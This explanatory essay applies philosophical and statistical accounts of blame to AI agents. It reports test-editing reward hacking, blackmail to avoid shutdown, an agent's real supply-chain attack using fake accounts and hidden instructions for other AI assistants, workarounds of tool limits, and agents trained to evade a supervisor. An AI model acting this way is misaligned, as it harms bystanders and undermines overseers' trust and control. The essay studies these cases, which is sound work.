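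Suppose the developer wants to evaluate a policy of always attempting a repair. The recorded agent attempted one with probability 0.08, so each attempt gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5. Two attempts each produced a repair worth 1, so the estimate is (2 × 12.5) ÷ 100 = 0.25. For a policy of always reporting, each of the two reports is worth 0.4 and gets a weight of 50, so the estimate is (2 × 50 × 0.4) ÷ 100 = 0.4.

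The method requires overlap, meaning that the recorded policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. (Angell and colleagues' importance sampling similarly requires that their altered model be able to produce any answer the original could.) Under the 0.9 cutoff, the recorded agent always edits the tests. If we use the formula to evaluate a policy of always reporting, every run gets a weight of 0, so the estimate is 0. There are no runs in which the agent reported, so this estimate doesn't show that a report would have been worthless.

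Small probabilities can make the estimate unreliable even when there is overlap. If three of 100 runs had by chance produced a report, the formula would have valued always reporting at 0.6, although a report is never worth more than 0.4. Long runs make this worse, as Yang and colleagues note, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of almost 14,000.

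Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the recorded probabilities account for everything that affected both the action and its result. If the agent attempted repairs mainly when its reasoning had found a promising lead, its eight attempts would make a policy of always attempting a repair look too good. The developer would need to use the agent's probability of attempting a repair given what it had already written, or have it attempt repairs in some randomly chosen cases.

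### Replaying a choice with the same noise

Off-policy evaluation gives an average over many runs. Working out what the agent would have done in one particular run requires holding that run's randomness fixed. In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed doing this with a standard sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick.

The trick assigns each action a random number g = −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then adds g to the natural logarithm of the action's probability and picks the action with the highest total. This selects each action with exactly its own probability. To replay the choice under different conditions, one keeps the same random numbers and changes the probabilities.

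Suppose an instruction to leave the tests alone would have changed the agent's probabilities from 90%, 8% and 2% to 30%, 50% and 20%. The table shows one possible run.

| Action | Random number | Total without the instruction | Total with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | 0.2 | **0.09** | −1.00 |
| Attempt a repair | 1.1 | −1.43 | **0.41** |
| Report failure | 0.5 | −3.41 | −1.11 |

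The agent edited the tests in this run, but with the instruction and the same random numbers, it would have attempted a repair. If nobody recorded the random numbers, an evaluator can draw many sets that would have led to the recorded action, then replay each with the instruction.

Replaying does not require overlap, because an action that the old policy never took can still be selected under the new probabilities. But it requires the model's probabilities under the new conditions, and it predicts only the action, so the developer would still have to run the attempt to find out whether the repair worked.

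It also assumes a particular method of sampling the agent's action. Another method draws a single number between 0 and 1, and picks editing if it is below 0.9, a repair if it is between 0.9 and 0.98, and a report otherwise. With the instruction, the boundaries move to 0.3 and 0.8. The two methods produce the same frequencies as each other, with or without the instruction, but their replays differ.

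| What the agent did | Replays with Gumbel noise | Replays with a single number |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the tests (90 runs) | 30 edits, 42 attempts, 18 reports | 30 edits, 50 attempts, 10 reports |
| Attempted a repair (8 runs) | 8 attempts | 8 reports |
| Reported failure (2 runs) | 2 reports | 2 reports |

Under the Gumbel method, one action can replace another only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the other's. This seems sensible, and it means that an instruction to leave the tests alone cannot turn an attempted repair into an edit of the tests. But the frequencies in the record cannot show which method is right. If the scaffold logged its random numbers, the developer could replay the run to see exactly what the program would have done, but the answer would then depend partly on how a programmer had written the sampler.

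Calculating average regret over the 100 runs does not require any of this, because it depends only on frequencies and values, but assigning blame for a single run may. If the developer forgot the instruction and the agent edited the tests, the chance that the instruction would have led to an attempted repair in that run is 47% by one method and 56% by the other, so the most anyone can fairly claim is that there was about a 50% chance.

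## Tools, permissions and ways out: what a scaffolded agent can be blamed for

A developer who forgets to tell a coding agent to leave the tests alone shares the blame if the agent edits them. The agent's share depends on what it could have done instead, which depends on which of its surroundings we hold fixed. If the scaffold restarts every run until the tests pass, the agent has no way to stop, but the same model could stop if it had a command that ends the run. Whether lacking that command excuses the agent depends on whether we count the command as part of the agent or as part of its circumstances.

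### Where the system ends

Harding and Sharadin would treat whatever stays the same across all of a model's evaluations as part of the model. They ignore the hardware, because people rarely make claims about what a model can do on a particular chip. When a scaffold chains many model calls in complex ways, they think it makes more sense to call the whole arrangement a new model.

They also separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model that could not create malware by itself may still help an inexperienced programmer create it.

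The coding agent's options depend heavily on where the boundary lies. Suppose a monitor blocks edits to the tests and the scaffold restarts any run that ends in a report.

| Subject | What is held fixed | Options |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Only the trained model | Edit the tests, attempt a repair, or stop and report, since some scaffold would allow each of them |
| The model with its tools | Also its commands and file permissions | The same three, if it has a command that ends the run |
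| The whole deployment | Also the monitor and the automatic restarts | Attempt a repair |

Harding and Sharadin designed their rule for measuring capabilities, and it works less well for assigning blame. If every evaluator used the same restarting scaffold, the lack of a way to stop would count as a feature of the model until one evaluator tried a different scaffold, and then as a feature of the surroundings. The agent would gain or lose an excuse for an earlier run even though nothing about that run had changed.

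A better way to assign blame is to ask what each party could have changed. The coding agent cannot rewrite its scaffold during a run, so we hold the restarts fixed when we judge the agent, but not when we judge the developer, who could have removed them. This extends Knowles's proposal to hold fixed everything outside the agent's will. A single run therefore has a separate option set for each party we judge.

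### Degrees of blame

Blame also comes in degrees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula that compares an action with every alternative the agent had. For an action a, an alternative b and some harm, the calculation begins with how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative:

δ = P(harm given a) − P(harm given b), or 0 if that is negative.

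The next step discounts this difference if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame for a relative to b = δ × (N − extra cost of b) ÷ N.

The extra cost is 0 if b is no more costly than a. Whoever is judging has to choose N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less costs matter. The degree of blame for a is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

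The discount is meant for cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and would have survived if Bob had sacrificed himself, so δ is 1. Few people would blame Bob, and the formula also assigns him little blame if N is close to the cost of his life.

Blame in this sense is always for a particular outcome. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull the lever has no blame for the five deaths, but has a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth, before any discount for cost.

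For the coding agent, harm here means that the run ends with broken software and no honest warning. Editing the tests makes this certain. An attempted repair fails three times in four, and the hypothetical agent doesn't report its failures, so the chance of harm is 75%. A report reduces it to 0. The example assumes a cost of 0 for editing the tests, 0.2 for attempting a repair (in computing time and delay), and 0.05 for reporting, with N set to 0.5.

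| Alternative to editing the tests | Reduction in the chance of harm | Extra cost | Blame for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a repair | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| Stop and report | 1 | 0.05 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

The agent's degree of blame in each of the 90 runs is 0.15 if it can only edit the tests or attempt a repair, and 0.9 if the scaffold also gives it a command to stop and report.

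The same formula applies to the developer. Suppose that without a stop command, the agent edits the tests in 92 runs out of 100 and attempts a repair in 8, of which 2 succeed, so the chance of harm is 98%. Suppose also that with a clearly described stop command, the agent would have reported failure in 60 runs, edited the tests in 32 and attempted a repair in 8, again with 2 successes. The chance of harm would then have been 38%, which is 60 percentage points lower. If adding the command has a cost of 0.05, the developer's degree of blame for leaving it out is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.15 for the agent. The two figures don't have to add up to 1, because each comes from a separate comparison.

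The probabilities in the formula are those the agent would have assigned before acting. If the coding agent was 60% confident that a repair would work, its blame for not attempting one rises from 0.15 to 0.36. So overconfidence increases the blame of an agent that didn't try. Luck makes no difference, so an attempted repair has a degree of blame of 0.75 relative to a report, even in the two runs where it worked. This is harsh on an honest effort, and the blame would be lower if the agent reported its failed repairs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as only one part of moral responsibility, which also requires that the action actually caused the harm.

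Intention is the remaining ingredient. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Suppose a separate program listed every edited test for the developer, so that edits could no longer mislead anyone. If the coding agent still edited the tests just as often, then in the original runs it was probably only trying to make the tests pass, not to mislead the developer.

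If we judge an agent by its own beliefs, it could escape blame by believing something convenient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore assume that the agent's beliefs are reasonable, and for AI agents this assumption can matter more than anything else in the formula. Deciding which costs to count is also hard. If the developer deleted the agent after every report of failure, and we counted deletion as a further cost of 0.4, the agent's blame relative to reporting would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Its overall degree of blame would drop to 0.15, the figure for not attempting a repair. The formula also treats letting Tom die to save oneself exactly like killing Tom to save oneself, although most people see a large difference.

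### Guaranteed prevention

Some logicians, including Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, have developed a stricter definition, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had a strategy, in the sense used in alternating-time temporal logic, that guaranteed prevention. The coding agent has no strategy that is certain to repair the software. Without a stop command, it is therefore not responsible for leaving the developer with broken software and no warning, even though attempting a repair would have reduced the chance of that by a quarter. With the command, it is responsible in all 90 runs where it edited the tests and in the six where its repair failed.

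This definition is easy to apply when one agent can determine the outcome alone, but with several agents it can leave nobody responsible. Suppose that a release goes ahead unless both a coding agent and a review agent object, and the coding agent decides first. It doesn't object, and broken software goes out. The coding agent could not have guaranteed a different result, because the review agent might not have objected. Once the coding agent had failed to object, the review agent could not have stopped the release either, so neither is responsible under this definition.

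Naumov and Tao call the set of such outcomes a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they prove that when every agent can see all earlier moves, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one agent alone can settle the result either way. When agents have only partial information, the class of procedures without a gap lies strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

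Developers can still have several agents check one another. The theorem covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and a developer mostly needs someone to be responsible when broken software goes out. Letting either agent stop the release by itself is enough for that, because if the software still goes out, each of them could have prevented it and didn't. Few people will want to blame anyone for a blocked release, but there would still be a gap there if the coding agent objected, since neither agent could then have guaranteed that the release went ahead.

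Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a more useful answer in the original case. If the coding agent thought there was a 50% chance that the review agent would object too, its silence made the bad release 50 percentage points more likely, so its degree of blame is 0.5 before any discount for cost. The review agent's degree of blame is 0 because it acted too late to change the outcome. A designer can still use the strategic definition before any run to check that somebody will always have the power to prevent the harm.

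### Finding the decisive error

When a team of agents fails, its developer usually wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Harding and Sharadin's suggestion to treat a complex scaffold as one new model doesn't help with this, because the developer has to examine the agents and their steps separately.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines an action as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have turned failure into success. If there are several, the earliest counts. Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the responsible agent and step, and then asked language models to find them. The best method picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are probably out of date.

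The problem with the definition of a decisive error is harder to fix, because the definition depends on which actions count as available to the agent. Suppose a planning agent writes a vague plan, a coding agent edits the tests and a review agent approves the result. If any text counts as a "correct action", the planning agent could have written out the complete repair and told the others to copy it. Its plan would then be the decisive error in nearly every failure. To avoid this, the evaluator has to replace the vague plan only with something the planning agent could reliably have produced with what it knew, such as a clearer plan.

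Some failures also have no decisive error under this definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Had Suzy not thrown, the bottle would have shattered anyway. Similarly, if a second agent would have edited the tests had the first one left them alone, replacing the first agent's action does not turn failure into success.

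The account of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl handles this by holding extra facts fixed. We keep the fact that Billy did not throw and suppose that Suzy did not throw either. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. By the same reasoning, the first agent's edit was a cause of the failure. But that agent's degree of blame is 0 if it was certain that the second agent would have stepped in, since leaving the tests alone would not have made the harm less likely. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse from a person, and there is no obvious reason to accept it from an agent. An evaluator can avoid this problem by assessing blame for the narrower outcome that this agent misled the developer.

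### Adding a way out

If options affect blame, researchers who restrict a model's options in an experiment also restrict what they can conclude from its behaviour. In the best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Of the 16 models tested from several companies, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail most often, each in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

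Critics objected that the scenario left the models almost nothing acceptable to do. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm. Anthropic had disclosed a similar restriction in an earlier version of the test, in its system card for Claude Opus 4. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers had to design a scenario that left it only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement.

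The criticism limits what we can conclude from the rates, but it does not excuse the models. They could always have accepted replacement, which would certainly have prevented the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives them a low degree of blame only if we set the cost of shutdown to the model close to N, like the cost of Bob's death. Even then, people don't normally excuse someone who commits blackmail to keep a job. The rates measure what models do when every harmless option means failing at their goal, so they don't predict how often a model with ordinary options would blackmail anyone.

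In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested what happens when the models have one more option. The idea came from companies, which try to keep employees from turning against them by providing a safe place to take a grievance. In one condition, the model could escalate its concern to an outside body that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Across ten models and 66,600 samples, the average rate of blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. Adding an email bulletin about compliance lowered it to 0.85%.

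An escalation channel of this kind guarantees a pause, so a model that uses it avoids immediate shutdown. The model gets much of what blackmail would have secured, with far less harm to anyone else. The stop option in *ImpossibleBench* offered no such benefit, yet the two OpenAI models cheated far less once they had it. A model that still does harm when it has an easy, harmless alternative is much harder to excuse.

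On Knowles's view, an agent has an excuse if anyone in its circumstances would have done the same. An evaluator can test this directly by putting other models in the same scaffold, with the same tools and instructions, and seeing whether they do the same, an experiment that is rarely possible with people.

### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

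In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that a target might use, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The project did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that nobody was harmed.

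During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, it would be much less to blame. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code.

The researchers started from a summary of the run. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their work into a summary like this and continue from it. The researchers replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. The model either resumed the task or answered direct questions about it. A separate program simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing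 reached the real internet.

When given about four clarifications and asked, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it carried on with the attack even in all 25 runs that had 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The other 22 runs are important for judging the model. Its weights, its tools and the situation were the same as before, and it stopped when the summary told it to. Stopping was therefore open to Mythos 5 all along, on each account that leaves its inclinations open. It wasn't being carried along by something it could not interrupt. (Stopping did not mean putting things right. Across all the models, those that broke off the attack typically left in place what they had already done to the maintainer.)

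Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were mostly poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and every one they observed was an argument that the maintainer was not real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers have such a file in their projects.

Some of the less common arguments are about options. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable. In about a quarter, it pointed out that the other routes were blocked and concluded that the remaining one must be intended. This reasoning assumes that there is an acceptable way to succeed. An agent that counted reporting failure among its options would not have needed to assume that.

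Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task. They suspect that training favoured models that reason this way, though they say their evidence is indirect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require beliefs to be reasonable, so an evaluator should use the probabilities that the evidence supports rather than the model's own. Otherwise, a model that wrongly concludes that its victims are fictional would escape blame. If a model assigns only a 2% chance to its target being a real person, then by that estimate its degree of blame for harming a real person can't be more than 0.02. If the evidence supports 90%, the figure could be as high as 0.9.

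The institute also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly specified target. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
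| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 cannot be excused on the grounds that any model in its position would have done the same, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score 0%. But a low rate is not always to a model's credit. GPT-5.5 mostly held off because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, and it might well have gone further with better tools. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply without those obstacles.

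The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of it comes from better training rather than from suspicion of a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for a different reason, since in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

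### Sharing the blame with the people who set up the test

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". In the replays, adding the short "DO NOT ATTACK" section cut the rate of continued attacks from 100% to 12%, which gives a rough idea of how much a clear instruction might have helped. With only 25 runs, the true rate with the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An instruction at the start of the task might also have had a different effect from one in a summary many steps later.

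Disconnecting the internet would have prevented the attack altogether, but at a higher cost. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. An exercise with fewer tools might have missed real capabilities. That loss counts as a cost in the formula, but it probably would not come close to N when the alternative is an attack on a stranger.

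Anthropic's own hacking incidents, the first three of which it reported on 30 July, differ importantly in that Claude was misinformed about its environment. Anthropic says that in four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The Decoder reports that the company at first blamed infrastructure and human error, arguing that the models had reasonably assumed the systems were simulated and that a prompt clearly stating the scope might have prevented the incidents.

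A false statement from the people in charge is a much better excuse than a file of instructions for Claude, but it stops being one once there is enough evidence against it. SecurityBrief notes that one of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it concluded that the system was real. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

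These explanations are compatible, because the people who ran the tests could have prevented the attacks by changing the scaffold, and the models could have prevented them by stopping. Blaming one does not reduce what the other could have done. The institute now reaches a similar practical conclusion, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Restrictions that leave another route open

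Most unsanctioned actions are less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds from the company's tests and everyday work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, found ways to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these far less serious than the hacking incidents and says they had little effect.

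The last two are workarounds. If a shortened link to a page gets past a limit on the fetching tool, fetching that page is still one of the model's options, even if the designer meant the limit to remove it. The designer's intention does affect how we should judge the model for fetching the page, since a limit is usually good evidence that the designer did not want it fetched.

*Permission* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A file permission determines whether an agent's command will work, and so which actions it can take. Permission from a person determines which of those actions are acceptable. An evaluator who leaves forbidden actions off the list of the agent's options will miss the workarounds available to it. Assuming that every action that works is allowed would leave the evaluator no grounds for blaming the agent.

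The security company Aikido tested an agent that faced both kinds of limit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a simulated gym whose website let members book only one week ahead. Only the website's interface enforced this rule, so an agent could get around it by sending requests directly to the booking system. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in nine of ten runs. In two runs it found that the system did not check who owned a reservation, and cancelled somebody else's. In one case this moved its user up the waiting list.

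Nobody had told the agent to exploit anything. It could have booked within the week or told its user that the class was full. How much we blame it for booking past the limit depends a good deal on whether it had seen the rule. The gym's programmers should have enforced the rule properly, but that makes little difference to how we judge the cancellation. Even an agent that had honestly mistaken the limit for a quirk of the website would have had no good reason to think it could cancel a stranger's place.

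Instructions can also push a model towards an action it should have declined. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a police tip page, the obvious example task is to submit a tip. The model could have invented a harmless task, such as finding a phone number, or skipped the page. The exercise's designers could have foreseen that some random pages would have forms with real consequences, and used copies of the pages instead.

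Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Claude can no longer send a form to a real police force or reach a real server during these evaluations. The change removes the opportunity but does not make the model any less inclined to look for workarounds.

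## Monitored agents: blocked actions and corrigibility

A monitor that silently blocks edits to the tests takes an opportunity away from the coding agent, much as cutting off web access did for Claude. Since the edit could never have happened, we have to decide how much to blame the agent if it sends the command and how much credit it deserves if it doesn't.

### The intervener who never acts

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. He starts with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make Jones do it, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt holds that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without the threat,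 because the threat did not lead him to act.

A critic could reply that Jones was still free to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before decisions of one kind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it, by manipulating his brain if necessary. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he seems fully responsible, because everything happened exactly as it would have without Black.

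The counterpart to Jones is a coding agent that leaves the tests alone of its own accord, though a monitor would have blocked any edit. On Frankfurt's view, it deserves as much credit as an agent without a monitor, provided the monitor did not influence what the agent did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes several ways to defend the principle. Some philosophers say that responsibility requires only a general ability to do otherwise, which Jones keeps because Black never interferes with his brain. Critics reply that the principle was always about what a person could do in the circumstances. Clarke argues that using a masked ability may not be up to the agent, which supports the critics.

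Other philosophers look for a small alternative that Black leaves open. Jones could not have avoided making the decision, but he could have avoided making it on his own, since Black might have had to make him do it. John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can explain responsibility. If Black steps in, he does something to Jones, and Jones himself does nothing different.

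A more technical defence concerns the sign Black relies on. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something earlier has settled his decision, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will say he isn't responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently after the sign appeared, so he had an alternative. Derk Pereboom responds with the example of Joe, who is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. Joe could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. A device would intervene if such a reason occurred to him, but none does, and he claims the deduction. Nothing determined his decision, yet he could not have decided otherwise without first setting off the device.

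Not everyone is persuaded by such stories. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism but that Frankfurt's argument is a bad one. Others restrict the principle to ordinary circumstances, where nobody like Black is around. That restriction is little help with AI agents, because many of them are ordinarily monitored.

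Most monitors leave an agent with more than a flicker of freedom. Black would prevent the decision itself, whereas the coding agent's monitor acts only after the agent sends a command. The agent is more like the man in John Locke's example who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. He couldn't have left, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he could have protested or tried to get out, so he can be responsible for deciding to stay. Similarly, the coding agent can send the command or not, and either would be its own doing. Both sides of the dispute over Frankfurt's story can therefore hold it responsible for the commands it sends.

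### Koon's argument that options depend on the outside world

Interveners are also a problem for the theory that an agent's options are its decisions. Hedden required that an agent be able to take each of its options, and that any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that these requirements conflict, even if the second applies only to agents with entirely identical internal mental states.

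Suppose you can decide to invest your savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. You don't know that a guardian angel would alter your brain before you could decide to jump. You don't want to jump, and you buy the tickets. On Hedden's 2012 view, the angel's presence exempts you from the demands of rationality. Koon finds this implausible, because you should still have invested the money.

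By 2015 Hedden had narrowed the exemption to cases where the intervener would block the option that seems best to the agent. Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would block the decision to invest. Jumping into the woodchipper instead of buying the tickets would still be irrational. Koon concludes that an intervener removes only the options that would trigger it. Since the imp is not part of anyone's mental state, two people in the same mental state can have different options.

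Koon's more general argument does not need an intervener:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a second agent in exactly the same mental state who dies an instant later, for example under an unseen bus.
2. Making a decision takes time, so the second agent cannot make one. If options must be within an agent's ability, the second agent has none.
3. If agents in the same mental state always have the same options, the first agent has none either.
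4. Therefore, no agent ever has any options.

Since people clearly have options, one of the requirements must be wrong. Koon keeps the requirement of ability, because a theory without it could imply that we ought to do things we can't do. It follows that options depend partly on the outside world and that agents can be mistaken about them. A developer can easily reproduce the case in software by starting two identical copies of an agent and switching one off before it produces its next token. Only the other copy can still do anything.

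Koon accepts that, awkwardly, the theory gives no grounds for criticising your choice if you buy lottery tickets while wrongly believing that you could have invested, because you took the best option you really had. Koon suggests that we might still blame you if blame does not depend on abilities.

Schwarz draws a different conclusion from a similar case, in which a demon will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. If you have good reason to turn left, we should predict that the demon will strike you, not that you will turn right. A model of your choice therefore has to include turning left, even though you can't decide to do it. Schwarz sets such cases aside and keeps the rule that options must be achievable.

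Schwarz admits that merely suspecting that there is a demon may be a harder case. The suspicion seems to give you a reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would strike before you decided, so the probability that it strikes given that you decide to turn left is 0, and the danger doesn't affect the calculation.

This problem does not arise for a monitor that blocks commands. The agent can send a command whether or not the monitor is there, so the probability that the command will be blocked if sent is an ordinary number that the agent can take into account. A device that altered a model's internal activity before the model could settle on an action would be more like the demon.

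### A silent block on the four accounts

The four accounts differ on whether the coding agent in the monitored variant can change the tests, but under all four it can send the command.

| Account | Can it change the tests? | Can it send the command? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | No, because it would fail if it tried | Yes |
| Dispositional | It has the general ability, which the monitor masks | Yes |
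| Modal | Not if we hold the monitor fixed | Yes |
| Decision-theoretic | No, although it has every reason to think it can | Yes |

An evaluator can avoid most of the dispute by stating which action is in question. Editing the tests belongs on a list of the agent's capabilities, but not in a prediction of what will happen to the files. To judge the agent's choice, the evaluator should ask whether the agent sent the command to edit the tests.

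The monitor does not change the agent's degree of blame for choosing to edit the tests rather than stop and report. It is still 0.9, because the agent had no reason to suspect a block. However, the agent is not responsible for misleading the developer, because the edit never took effect.

### When the chosen action is not the one carried out

A monitor that operates during training can also affect what an agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. Langlois and Everitt add another function:

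P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s if the agent's policy is π.

Without a monitor, the distribution of executed actions is the same as π(a | s). If a monitor replaces each of the coding agent's edits to the tests with doing nothing, the agent does nothing 90% of the time, attempts a repair 8% of the time and makes a report 2% of the time. If the monitor instead limits the agent to permitted actions and scales up their probabilities, the agent attempts a repair 80% of the time and makes a report 20% of the time. The function that gives this distribution can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers an overseer who inspects a model's internal activity, or simulates its behaviour elsewhere, before letting it act.

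Langlois and Everitt compare four learning algorithms. One of them, Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, assuming that the agent always takes the best action afterwards. They prove that Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified an action. The proof requires the agent to keep experiencing every action in every state. A monitor that blocked every edit would break this condition, because the agent would never learn how much reward an edit leads to.

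Sarsa is similar, but it assumes the agent will continue with its current policy. One version, Virtual Sarsa, uses the next action the policy would choose and ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually carried out, so it accounts for modifications to future actions but not to the current one. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn more reward, so they account for every modification.

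In one experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it got the other one. In the simulation, it earned 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in it. In reality, the same actions earned 2 and 3. But before the agent could start the real task, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the agent exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3. The average rewards in the table follow from these numbers.

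| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed both tasks properly would average a reward of 1.8. None of the algorithms learned to do that, and each produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt think the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see what is wrong with them.

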